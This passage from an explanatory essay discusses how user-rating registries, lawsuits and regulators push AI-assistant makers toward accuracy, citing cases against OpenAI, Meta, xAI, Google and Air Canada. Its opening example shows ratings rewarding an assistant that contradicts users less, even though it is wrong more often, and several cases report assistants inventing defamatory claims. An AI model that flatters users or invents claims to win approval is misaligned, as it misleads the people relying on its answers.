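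Suppose assistant A is right 95% of the time and contradicts the user in 10% of its answers, while assistant B is right 80% of the time and contradicts the user in 2%. Users notice one error in 20 and give those answers a bad rating. They also give a bad rating to half of the answers that contradict them. A then gets bad ratings for about 5.25% of its answers and B for about 2%. The registry would rate B as better, even though its records are signed and cannot be tampered with.

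Asking customers again a month later would help when events have since shown whether a claim was true. A better use of these registries would be for organisations such as Full Fact to post their results as signed verdicts in the validation registry, each tied to a version of the assistant. The ledger would then preserve evidence from people who had checked the answers.

### Courts and regulators

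Legal liability gives companies a reason beyond reputation to avoid misleading people. In the repeated-sale argument, a company that misleads people risks losing their future business. A court can also make the company pay damages, even if no customers leave.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT, answering a journalist's question about a lawsuit, invented an accusation that he had embezzled money. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI before trial. It held that a reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because ChatGPT displayed warnings that it could be wrong. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had suffered no damage, since the journalist discovered the error and never published the claim.

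The ruling gives companies a reason to display warnings, but not to make their assistants accurate. It may also help companies less as assistants improve, because a company that advertises reliable answers will find it harder to argue that no reasonable person would believe them.

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its assistant had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in AI. The settlement set no legal precedent, and it gave someone with strong political views a say over the assistant.

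In Germany, the campaign group Campact went to court because xAI's Grok had posted on X that taxpayers funded the group. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, treating the posts on Grok's account as the company's own statements. The same month, a Frankfurt court refused to block a Google AI Overview about a medical operation. A doctors' association had called the overview false, but the court found that, read as a whole, it was not wrong.

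Regulators have acted against companies that exaggerate their products' accuracy. The FTC accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it was only 53% accurate in tests on general writing. The FTC's 2025 order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for such claims. By the same principle, a company that publishes its own assistant's track record would need reliable evidence for it.

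Defamation law protects the people an answer describes. Wrongly saying that a town's water is safe defames nobody, so a misled reader would need a different legal claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal awarded about C$812, including interest and fees, to a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the airline was giving its own customer information about its own prices, while an assistant that relays a water company's notice is passing on another organization's information.

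An older American case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), is closer. Two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate a poisonous one and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. But Putnam had neither written nor edited the book. The company behind an assistant can't make that defence so easily, because its own software generated the sentence that left out "northern".
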